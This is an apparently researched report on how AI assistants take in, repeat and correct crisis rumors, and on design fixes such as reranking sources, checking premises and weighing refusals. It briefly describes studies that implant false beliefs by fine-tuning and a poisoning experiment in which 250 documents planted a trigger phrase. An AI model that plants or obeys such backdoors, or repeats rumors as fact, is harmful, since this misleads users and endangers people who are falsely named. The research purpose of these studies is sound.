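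Training data with a January 9 cutoff could have included the posts but not the analysis. It might also have included the police update, which gave the right figures. But the posts seem to have taken their number from that update, so it was probably published too early to refute them. A model would have had to detect the mismatch between the posts and the update on its own. If a rumor had no such official source, data with that cutoff would contain only the rumor.

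Few rumors would stay in a model only because its training data ended before a correction appeared. If a first fact-check takes about four days, as it did for the typical election story that got one, this mainly affects rumors from the last few days before the cutoff. Claims that nobody corrects are probably a bigger problem. More than half of the election stories never got a fact-check, so a later cutoff would not have helped with those. A crawler may also copy a news page in the morning and miss a correction that editors add in the afternoon.

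### Does repetition matter more than the source?

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed a model called OLMo through its training and found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether the model recalls it. The link appeared early and grew stronger. The study covered true facts, but repetition would presumably help a model recall a widely copied rumor too.

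Whether the false versions agree may also matter. Suppose 100 documents answer a question and 50 are right. If the other 50 give five different wrong answers, ten each, a model that reproduces frequencies will give the right answer five times as often as any one wrong answer. If all 50 give the same wrong answer, the truth has no advantage. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) points out that this effect can make models look better at finding truth than they are. It also argues that training has more trouble accommodating unpredictable errors than coherent ones, so a consistent false account could survive. By that reasoning, a rumor poses the greatest risk to a model once its many versions have converged.

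*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how many documents it takes to implant a false claim by giving a finished model, Llama 3.3 70B, further training on invented documents. In one set, cakes were said to bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. In another, the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. The false claims usually began to take hold between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a new law of gravity, took more documents.

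The model accepted the claim about equally whether the training documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that when documents were in the prompt, models favored government sources over social media users. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the invented documents in the training experiment all agreed, so the model never had to choose between a credible source and a dubious one.

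These document counts are a poor guide to ordinary training, because half of the text in the main experiments supported a single falsehood, a far higher share than any rumor could reach in a general web crawl. DFRLab cites a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes, in which as few as 250 malicious documents taught a model with 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. That is much simpler than teaching a model a false account of an event.

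Indirect evidence suggests that the balance of text in training data affects real products. NPR describes research in *Nature* in which models gave more favorable answers about China's government when researchers asked in Chinese instead of English. The same pattern appeared for other countries with little media freedom. The researchers attribute it to state control of the media, though Chinese and English text differ in other ways. Tech Policy Press' *Language models trained on state media sources launder propaganda* warns that readers of such an answer can't see that it came from a state outlet. Readers also couldn't see the source of a rumor that a model recalled from training, because it would come without a link or a date.

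### What a model kept of the arson story

Few studies directly examine crisis rumors in model weights. The closest is *Misinformation Without Triggers*, in which Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false bushfire posts, and trained other copies on corrected versions of the posts or on neutral text. In the main experiment, 100 passages from the posts made up less than 2% of the training text. They then asked the models for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, without mentioning the false claim.

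Of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 claimed that police had arrested people for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out which part of the posts taught the story, Tian and Rizoiu rewrote the passages with each combination of number and wording.

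| Wording in the training passages | Number in the passages | Answers asserting arson arrests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrests for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 |
| Arrests for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 183 | 0 of 12 |
| Charges over alleged deliberate fires | 24 | 0 of 12 |

The model learned the story from the wording, whichever number went with it. Changing a figure in a misleading article would therefore leave most of the problem if a later model trained on that article.

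The experiment is small and covers one family of claims. The effect also varied widely between repeated runs, from two to eight answers in 12. The researchers do not suggest that any company trained a product on these posts. The experiment does show that a real crisis rumor can enter a model's weights from ordinary posts and reappear in answers to neutral questions.

### Training the truth back in

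DFRLab says the only way to fix harmful text in a model's weights is to retrain the whole model. Further training can at least correct direct answers. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, then trained them on the true ones. Afterwards, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons.

But the corrected models had trouble using the facts. The researchers tested this with a game in which a model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether France's capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule determines from the answers which of eight cards it should pick. Models that had learned false capitals before being corrected picked the right card 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that received the same corrective training but had never seen the falsehoods picked it 88.4% of the time.

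That severe result came from replacing the truth completely, which rarely happens with a rumor. When the false statements appeared alongside true ones, corrected models still scored 82.7% in the game. The size of the damage is uncertain because the researchers ran these correction tests with three repetitions on one model, and the corrective training itself made some other models less capable.

Training a model on more text doesn't reliably remove a falsehood either. In one test, 2,048 further training updates on text that left out the affected countries raised the number of false answers from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training a model on a year of unrelated news may therefore fail to remove an old rumor.

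### Fact-checks in the training data

NPR reports that Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles enter the training data. The paper appears to be *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, the audit in which models rejected 93% of fabrications that fact-checkers had debunked and 76% of the others. It found that even a single fact-check could move a model from hedging to rejection. Overall, the models rejected 81% of the fabrications and repeated 3%, and the remaining 16% of answers would have left users unable to tell whether the claim was true.

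The three rejection rates together imply that fact-checkers had covered only about 18 of the 63 fabrications, so the 93% depends on a small group of claims. The paper's evidence for the training explanation is that models shared vocabulary with the corrections, and it calls this evidence exploratory. In the bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected posts rarely made the arson claim, which is evidence that accurate text helps, but those models had not learned the rumor beforehand.

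A model may be unable to use a fact-check even if it was online before the model's training cutoff. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on 18 years of claims that the site PolitiFact had checked, so many of the articles probably predated the models' cutoffs. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the best setup had a macro F1 score (average performance across the verdict categories, with a maximum of 1) of 0.90 when the researchers supplied summaries of relevant fact-checks, and 0.27 without them. Matching PolitiFact's exact verdict is harder than rejecting a fabrication, which may explain part of the low score. Still, a fact-check in the prompt seems to help much more dependably than one that a model may have read in training.

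### When memory and a retrieved page disagree

A model that answers a question correctly on its own can still get it wrong after reading a document that contains a false claim. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested this by giving models passages that stated a false fact before they answered. Accuracy fell by 57 percentage points for Llama 3.3, 69 for GPT-OSS and 81 for GLM-4.7 when the passages had passed a suitability check, and by 14 to 27 points when they had failed it. Two of the three models had also judged the passages, which could exaggerate the link between the check and the drop in accuracy.

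Adding the truth to the prompt may not correct a model that has already adopted a rumor. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) examined 115 cases in which a model had adopted a false claim during a conversation. When the model was then given both a false "correction" and verified evidence for the truth, only 24 of the 115 answers were strictly correct. In a matching test that began with correct answers, 22 of the 115 final answers were strictly correct. The tests included a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and stronger models might do better.

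A model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping an old belief despite a true update. Slocum and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 spend four turns arguing against falsehoods implanted in other models. Models that had learned the falsehoods in training mostly held to them, and some cited invented supporting details. Telling the models that they had just learned something false made only a slight difference, and giving a reasoning model more time to think didn't help. In one example, its reasoning included the usual advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

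Models given the false claim only in their instructions used it readily in tasks but often dropped it when challenged. This evidence suggests that a falsehood in the prompt is easy to introduce and fairly easy to correct, while training one into a model takes many documents but makes it hard to correct by argument. The challenger offered arguments but no web pages, so the debate doesn't show how such a model would respond to a police statement found in its own search.

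In Full Fact's trial, Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. This may be a real example of an old belief persisting despite newer information, since Mamdani took office only in January 2026 and Grok's training data may have ended before then.

If a rumor spread in the last weeks before a model's training cutoff, the model would probably follow the pages it retrieves over its memory, because few documents about the event would have reached its training data. This is an inference from experiments on capitals, cakes and invented passages. None of them tested a model that had learned a crisis rumor and then searched for news about it.

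## Do assistants' answers spread rumors further or check them?

When an assistant repeats a rumor, its answer can become evidence for the next person who searches. Suppose an assistant says that a gray van left the power station minutes before the explosion. A user posts a screenshot of the answer as proof, and a blogger writes an article about the post. A later search then returns more pages that mention the van. Models tend to treat a repeated claim as better supported, so the next assistant is more likely to repeat the story.

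Reporters and researchers have seen assistants repeat rumors and users post those answers as proof. There is partial evidence that such material then affects later answers, but nobody seems to have traced a single rumor from one wrong answer to a second that depended on the first. A correct answer may also stop someone from believing or sharing a rumor.

### Answers posted as proof

After the Bondi Beach attack, people who called the wounded lawyer Arsen Ostrovsky a crisis actor shared a reply in which Grok labeled his photograph fake, AFP reported, citing NewsGuard. Pro-Kremlin sources likewise used a Google summary to support their claim that Charlie Kirk had been on a Ukrainian list of enemies. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a center for AI research at Penn State, told CBS News that people tend to trust a machine more than a stranger online because they don't think of machines as partisan.

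People also post Grok's answers to correct each other. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (2026) compares 50 such corrections with 50 that people made directly.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges with Grok from the spring of 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. Most wrong answers therefore reach few people besides the one who asked. But the median doesn't show how far the rare exceptions spread, and these counts leave out screenshots. After Kirk's death, an account with more than two million followers posted an AI-generated video that distorted the suspect's features, and other users reposted it thousands of times. Assistants probably spread rumors further mainly through the few answers that popular accounts pick up.

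### Do the answers come back in later searches?

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) looks most closely at how posts affect Grok's answers. In June 2025, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, drew more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and challenged people to check with Grok, which contradicted him. Other users also asked, and Grok replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared under the video, 31% of the replies said it showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others placed it in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and Grok sometimes contradicted itself within the same minute.

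The earliest screenshot of the note dates from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it at 2:40. Grok used the note 67 times to call the video inauthentic, although some later replies still said the footage looked real. So new text on X can change Grok's answers within about a minute. The note was a correction attached to the post in question, but a false post might change them just as fast. DFRLab did not test whether Grok's own wrong replies influenced its later ones.

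The clearest example on the wider web of an assistant's output becoming a source is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI produces with Grok. PolitiFact found that many of its articles are copied almost entirely from Wikipedia and that the parts that differ are error-prone. The pages are often labeled "Fact-checked by Grok".

It isn't clear how often assistants rely on AI-written pages. According to *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), earlier audits of AI search engines had not checked whether the pages those engines cited were written by AI. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested what could happen if such pages became common. They warn that AI-written pages could first crowd out other sources and then let low-quality or malicious material into answers. When they added harmful pages, a standard keyword-based ranking method exposed about 19% of the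 harmful content, while rankers built on language models suppressed it better. These were controlled experiments, so they don't show how much of this material real searches return.

### How reliable are Grok and Perplexity as fact-checkers?

Indicator reported that "Is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted roughly 1.6 million English-language requests to Grok and Perplexity for fact-checks between February and September 2025 (the exact total differs between drafts). In a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64% of the time. In a later draft with 188 posts, Grok 3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9% of the time, and they agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

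The professionals also disagreed with each other on about 40% of posts, so these figures don't mean that Grok is wrong 40% of the time. But they do show that a user who treats one reply as a final verdict is relying on something fairly uncertain. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only 52.6% of the posts that both had checked, and on 13.6% one called the post true and the other false.

Users also ask about true posts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% of the posts to be true. That share depends on Grok's own judgment, but Perplexity agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts it could check and 80% of the "false" ones. An assistant can help by confirming a real report or do harm by denying one, as ChatGPT did with Maduro's capture. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named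 a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches, which makes them hard to check.

Grok's advantage over Community Notes is speed. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok replied a median of 2.7 minutes after a user asked, while the first Community Note that raters found helpful appeared a median of 21 hours after the post. For 85.7% of the posts that eventually got such a note, users had asked Grok before the note was visible. Until a note appears, Grok's answer may be the only check a reader sees.

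Grok also has the least information during the lag. In June 2025, it called an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv real, citing accurate coverage of the war by CBS, Newsweek and CNN that did not include the video. Grok did better with a rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent who was safe in Israel. In all of the more than 170 replies that DFRLab read, Grok said it could not verify the claim.

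Factnameh documented that during the 2026 war, Grok told users that footage of an earlier Israeli strike on Gaza showed Tehran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) also found cases from that war in which Grok was accurate and cited professional fact-checkers. It does not report how common either kind of answer was.

### How many people get news from assistants?

About 10% of people use AI chatbots for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The figures come from an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Only 1% call a chatbot their main source of news. Use ranges from 5% in the oldest age group to 17% in the youngest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette notes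 that use isn't rising in the United Kingdom or the United States.

A third of the people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge whether a source is reliable. Among all users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. In the 27 markets where the survey asked about links, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% of people said they always or often clicked through to the original source. So more than half of users probably don't often open the page behind an answer, which might be a blog repeating a rumor.

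People may use AI assistants much more during a crisis. Over four days in June 2025, Grok published roughly 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish. About 130,000 of them were about the war between Israel and Iran, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation or verification. RTÉ reported that X had its busiest day ever on March 1, 2026, the day after the next war with Iran began, and broke that record on March 2.

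### What does a wrong answer do to people's beliefs?

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political headlines along with a language model's fact-checks. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it was unsure about them. An assistant that accurately calls a fresh, false rumor "unconfirmed" could therefore make it seem more plausible.

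In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But when people knew that the check came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently.

AI models can persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people for a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. In the first experiment, a version without safeguards raised belief by 13.7 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points. Participants also trusted AI more after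 the model had misled them than after it had corrected them.

The damage was reversible in the first experiment. After the researchers told misled participants what had happened and had the model rebut its false claims, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. Real users rarely get such a correction, but they also rarely talk to a model that is trying to deceive them. A single mistaken reply would probably change beliefs less than these conversations did. None of these experiments measured belief after a real assistant's error about breaking news, such as when Grok falsely named Michael Mallinson as Kirk's killer.

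### Can an assistant talk people out of a conspiracy theory?

The best evidence that assistants can check rumors comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. They asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and give their evidence. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in three rounds that took about eight minutes in total. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets.

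In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. Among the treated believers, 27.4% ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The effect had not faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment group than in the control group.

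The model had no web access and relied entirely on its training data, which included years of investigation and rebuttal of the theories people named, such as those about the September 11 attacks or the Kennedy assassination. A professional fact-checker rated 128 claims from a sample of conversations and found 127 true and one misleading.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. Neither warning people that the AI would try to change their minds nor halving the length of its messages made a clear difference. When the model was told to persuade without facts or reasoned argument, belief fell by 3.8 points instead of 10.9. In a second experiment with GPT-5.2, a single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for the control. This is encouraging for assistants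 that answer a question with a single reply. But if the effect depends on facts, it should be weakest when few facts are available.

### Conspiracy theories about last week's shooting

In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), Costello, Rabb and colleagues tried the method after the attempt on Trump's life in Butler and after Kirk's death. The table compares these experiments with the 2024 ones. The effect size, d, is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's ratings varied.

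| Experiment | Where the model got its facts | Fall in belief compared with an unrelated chat | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older theories, first experiment | Training data | 16.8 points | 1.15 |
| Older theories, second experiment | Training data | 12.3 points | 0.79 |
| Trump shooting, 3–11 days afterward | Researchers' summary | 7.0 points | 0.38 |
| Kirk shooting, 6–8 days afterward | Researchers' summary and web search | 7.5 points | 0.37 |

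A shortage of facts may not be the only reason for the smaller effects. The experiments used different models, and the later ones included people whose answers were only possibly conspiratorial, so their belief had less room to fall.

The models knew nothing about either shooting from training, but the researchers gave them a summary compiled from major news organizations. It listed confirmed facts, rumors that investigators or reporters had already debunked, and questions that were still open. Even so, the model wrongly denied Kirk's murder in 34 conversations.

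The conversation itself also mattered, since belief fell only about one point more than in the control group among participants who read a list of 15 checked facts instead of talking to the model. After the Trump shooting, when little was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts than it had with older theories and more often urged caution, asked questions or recommended credible sources.

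It isn't known how long these effects last, because the follow-up surveys asked about other events and theories. Two months after the first Trump experiment, people who had talked to the debunking model were less likely to say that the truth about a second attempt on his life would stay hidden. But the Kirk conversations had no measurable effect on beliefs about a church shooting in Michigan a few weeks later.

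These experiments show what an assistant can do several days after an attack, once someone has summarized the facts, but not whether it could do the same in the first hours, when no summary exists and official statements may be wrong. A summary written the day after the Butler shooting might have repeated the Secret Service's mistaken denial about security requests, and a persuasive assistant relying on it could have talked people out of a partly true rumor.

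## Which changes to assistants reduce these errors?

Most methods for making assistants more reliable are designed to help them find or trust a correct page. On the first evening after an attack, that page may not exist yet, so a change that works well the next day can do nothing or make answers worse.

### Ranking and filtering pages by reliability

Credibility-aware retrieval chooses pages by the reliability of their source as well as by how well they match the query. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests a method that gives each type of source a weight and multiplies a page's similarity to the query by that weight. Suppose a blog post about the gray van scores 0.9 for similarity and a police statement about the explosion scores 0.6. If blogs had a weight of 0.3 and police forces a weight of 0.9, the blog post's score would fall to 0.27 and the statement's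 to 0.54, so the statement would rank first. On 120 health documents, the method retrieved less unreliable material than ranking by similarity alone.

Weighting reorders the results without removing any, so the blog post may still be among the ten pages the assistant reads. A filter discards some pages instead. The system in *From Questions to Trust Reports* (2026) looks up each page's web domain in a dataset that combines NewsGuard's ratings with other ratings, and uses the domain's score to help decide which pages to keep.

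Filtering out misleading pages could help even before a correction exists, because it can leave a set of pages with no answer, and models are much better at declining to answer in that case. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, Setiawan (2026) gave three small models five passages per question and told them to abstain if the passages held too little information. When no passage contained an answer, the models answered at most 3% of the time. When one passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, they answered 41.6% of the time. Of those answers, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were right.

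Other models are less predictable about declining to answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave four larger models passages that were on topic but lacked the answer. Google's Gemma declined 57.8% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron less than 1%. The test was harsh, since in most trials the conversation already contained a wrong answer. Filtering also has mixed results. In Hu and colleagues' TREK test, it helped two models against fabricated pages and hurt a third.

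Ratings are also based on a site's past, so none could have covered thedailyaus.world, the source of the Crabtree story, which was registered on the day of the Bondi Beach attack. A filter's designer has to choose a default score for such new sites. A low default would have kept out the fake article, along with any new blog by a real witness, and a middling one might have let in both.

Tests can avoid this difficulty. *ReliableRAG* (2026) adds three false documents per question, all written by a language model to support the same wrong answer. In its "ideal" setting, the false documents are given a score of 1 in advance and the Wikipedia documents a score of 10. A more realistic setting has a model assign the scores, but an hour after an attack there may be no good Wikipedia article to score.

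*MEDIAREF* (2026) works with written profiles of sources (media background checks) that cover ownership, editorial practices, politics and factual record. It cites an estimate that verifying a single claim can take a journalist a full day, whereas a profile can be ready before the attack. A profile can also include a warning that a source has a stake in a particular story, which a single score can't convey.

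### Checking what the question assumes

In a typical premise check, a model lists a question's assumptions, checks each one against documents, and then answers the question or corrects the user. For "why was the attack staged?", the model would check whether the attack was staged at all.

This check can also lead assistants to reject true assumptions in ordinary questions. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* compared several methods and found that those that caught more false assumptions generally rejected more true ones too. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged assumptions about simple facts using web search. It rejected 281 of 300 false assumptions, but also 71 of 300 true ones. On assumptions about cancer, it rejected 96 of 100 false ones and 80 of 116 true ones.

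The researchers read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found that about 13% contained a false assumption. At that share, answering without a check had the best overall score. Gemini's rates on simple facts help to explain why. Among 1,000 questions, the checker would catch about 122 of the 130 false assumptions but also reject about 206 of the 870 true ones, so more than 60% of its objections would be mistaken. If 300 of the 1,000 questions assumed something false, as might happen on the evening after an attack, the mistaken share would fall to 37%. Premise checking is therefore more useful when many people ask about false rumors.

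That calculation assumes the checker works as well on fresh news as on settled facts, which is unlikely. The checkers in the study tended to reject whatever they couldn't verify, and in the first hours after an event that includes many true reports. Such a checker could have led assistants to deny Charlie Kirk's death more often. A checker that could also return "no evidence either way" might avoid the problem.

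An assistant that misses a false premise can still answer correctly if its search is good. On the news questions that Suzgun and colleagues altered, Grok 4 flagged fewer falsehoods than Claude 4.5 Sonnet (59% against 78%) but answered more questions correctly (70% against 46%), because its search often found the right facts. Grok's advantage would shrink when those facts aren't online yet.

### Asking the assistant to look again

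Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, told NPR that it is almost always worth asking a chatbot to take a "second whack" at a question by looking at the evidence and sources and summarizing them. In *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, he treats the first answer as the model's initial exploration of a subject. While working with Google on a course about its AI Mode, he ran over a thousand tests and graded them with a program he had built. Almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers on average, though he gives no figures for the size of the improvement. For checking claims, he found it most useful to ask for the evidence for and against.

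Willison (2025), in *Is the LLM response wrong, or have you just failed to iterate*, describes an example from Caulfield where AI Mode usually handled a piece of misinformation correctly but occasionally accepted it as true. When asked for the evidence for and against a photograph being real, AI Mode was noncommittal at first but then concluded that the photograph was fake.

Controlled experiments suggest that a second pass over an answer helps when it brings in new evidence and does little otherwise. In *Why Didn't It Check?*, Bronder (2026) gave the model Qwen3-32B small tables with one value missing, told it not to guess, and let it look the value up. In 33 of 512 responses, the model gave a definite answer without having the value. When Bronder replayed those 33 cases with one more turn, the model withdrew its answer every time the turn supplied a value that undermined it, but never when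 the turn supplied nothing new. The tasks were artificial, and a second model never made the error.

Pagadala and colleagues put each model's own wrong answer back into a conversation and asked the question again. Without evidence, the models that gave an answer repeated the old one 84% to 95% of the time, depending on how confidently the earlier answer was worded. Even with passages that contained the right answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points when its earlier mistake was worded confidently, and by 32.9 points when a user insisted on the mistake.

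The researchers also tested two models that could search for themselves. Putting a page with the right answer at the top of the results often failed because the models didn't open it. Giving them the key passage directly, rather than an uninformative one, raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, though this test used only about 25 questions. In a separate comparison, returning 20 results per search instead of five found more of the right pages but changed accuracy by only half a point, well within the margin of error.

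Extra searching helped little in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026). A single search failed to find complete evidence for 19 claims that the available Wikipedia pages could have settled, and follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in any of the study's datasets. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested a simpler change, repeating the user's question after every page the model opened. This fixed 55 of 222 failed attempts (about a quarter) to find the outdated line in a fact sheet.

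A bare request to reconsider can make answers worse. Dev, Panda and Shrivastava (2025) found that repeatedly telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to "think again" lowered its accuracy by about 10% over nine turns. Digital Journal reports a test of newer models on 200 math and reasoning questions, in which Gemini 3 Pro mostly kept its correct answers when users challenged them, while GPT-5.2 sometimes dropped them. Caulfield is therefore sensible to insist on neutral follow-ups.

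When a rumor is an hour old, a second search will mostly find more copies of it, and asking for evidence on both sides may make an unfounded claim look like one side of a real debate. These follow-ups should work better a day later, when corrections exist but the first search may have missed them. Caulfield thinks platforms should nudge users to try them, since few people will think of it themselves.

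### Dating an answer and marking what is unverified

An assistant can report who made a claim, when, and whether anyone independent has confirmed it. On the afternoon of Kirk's shooting, an answer that police had caught the gunman would have been wrong. "As of 4:30 p.m., the FBI director says a subject is in custody" would have stayed accurate as a record, even after the man's release. The time also stays visible in a screenshot, so a person who sees the answer the next day can tell that it is old. Adding these details takes almost no extra work and helps even if no correction appears.

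It is less certain whether this leaves people with more accurate beliefs, because a model's expressions of doubt backfired in the experiment by DeVerna, Yan and colleagues. But those fact-checks didn't include times, and the wording may also matter. "Police have described the scene in detail and have not mentioned a van" gives the reader a reason for doubt, which "this is unclear" does not.

Warnings also need to come early. Morgan Wack told NPR that a late caveat is better than none, but he doubted that it excuses an answer that has already repeated the falsehood several times. ChatGPT did better when NPR asked it how many people had signed a petition calling for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It wrote that the numbers appeared to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. Knowing this helps readers even if nobody has refuted the numbers.

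Attribution helps only if it is accurate. NPR cites research from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of those claims lacked citations, and a small share were fabricated.

### When should an assistant decline to answer?

Refusals reduce false answers, but they also leave people uninformed about real events. When chatbots stopped refusing NewsGuard's prompts between 2024 and 2025, they gave more false answers but also debunked more false claims.

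In an example with invented figures, an assistant gets 1,000 questions on the evening after an attack, 700 about real events and 300 about false rumors. When it answers, it is right on 90% of the questions about real events. It repeats the rumor in 25% of the rumor questions and casts doubt on it in the rest. A more cautious version declines 80% of the rumor questions, but it also declines 30% of the questions about real events because it can't tell the two groups apart perfectly.

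| Policy | Good answers | False answers | No answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 855 | 145 | 0 |
| Decline selectively | 486 | 64 | 450 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

The cautious version gives 81 fewer false answers and 369 fewer good ones. It is the better choice only if a false answer does more than about 4.6 times as much harm as a good answer does good. That may be true when people ask who the gunman was, since a wrong name can endanger an innocent person. It is less likely for practical questions. If 50 of the 700 questions ask whether a building or road is safe, the cautious version leaves 15 of them unanswered and reduces the wrong answers only from five to three or four.

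These rates are hard to achieve in practice. Setiawan tested a procedure in which the model answers once from the passages and once from memory, and abstains if the answers conflict. This reduced how often the model answered from misleading passages, from 41.6% to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. It would do little for breaking news, because when the model has no confident answer from memory, the procedure keeps the answer from the passages, which could be the rumor after an attack.

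A detector that looks for disagreement between documents may be more useful. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) combined such a detector with the model's confidence to decide which biomedical questions to answer, and measured accuracy on the 75%, 50% or 25% of questions that the method rated safest. When the model was given only wrong documents, accuracy was 7.2 to 33.4 points higher on average than when using the model's confidence alone to choose the questions.

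Rules that suit settled topics can cause errors on a new event. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) instructs a model not to abstain if any document supports an answer, and says disagreement alone is no reason to abstain. Those instructions keep the model from needlessly abstaining on ordinary controversies, but they could also require it to answer based on one blog post about a gray van.

An assistant could instead look for evidence that the answer is not yet known. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) classifies documents by whether they give a model grounds to abstain, for example by indicating that a question has no answer. A police statement that officers have not identified a suspect would give such grounds, and it may be the best source available on the first evening.

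Users also lose less when an assistant withholds individual claims rather than refusing to discuss the whole subject. After the Butler shooting, Meta AI gave a generic reply with no information about the attack. It could have confirmed that someone had shot at Trump while declining to say whether the Secret Service had refused extra protection.

### Going back to earlier answers

An assistant could keep a list of answers that relied on unverified claims, search again later, and tell the user if the answer has changed. Full Fact's trial gives some evidence that asking again works, although it had no comparison group. Grok also picked up the Community Note about the fake airport video almost at once, but people who had asked earlier saw the right answer only if they came back.

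Rechecking answers would have a modest cost. At Anthropic's price of $10 per thousand searches, rechecking a million answers with one search each would cost $10,000, plus the cost of running the model. Choosing when to recheck is harder, because a single recheck after an hour would miss most corrections. The company would also have to store people's questions and have a way to contact them.

An assistant that sent an alert every time its answer changed would send some false alarms, because some answers would change for no good reason. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* reports that the accuracy of the same single-search system differed by two to five points between two runs. The assistant should therefore send an alert only when it finds a new source.

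### Licensed news feeds

An assistant can't use a report that its search tool isn't allowed to read. A contract with a publisher or news agency can give it access. The BBC restricts AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies such as Perplexity. Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers to questions based on BBC reports, while GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% and Claude never did. They suspect Grok's higher rate reflects looser crawling practices more than better search. They also cite an analysis by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, which found no BBC reporting in ChatGPT's answers about UK news.

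Even so, GPT-5 and Claude answered most of the questions correctly, because other sites carried the same facts. Fewer other sites have the facts in the first hour after an attack, so a direct feed could matter more then. Suzgun and colleagues compared different assistants, so researchers would still need to test this by comparing the same assistant with and without the feed on the same evening.

A licensed news feed would mostly help an assistant confirm that an event happened. It would help less with rumors that reporters haven't examined, and it can carry mistakes, as when CBS News picked up the false claim about one of the Bondi Beach gunmen. It also wouldn't help an assistant that fails to use the reports it can already find, as happened when Grok credited Crabtree. Licensing costs money and may favor publishers large enough to negotiate.

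### What if the established sources are wrong?

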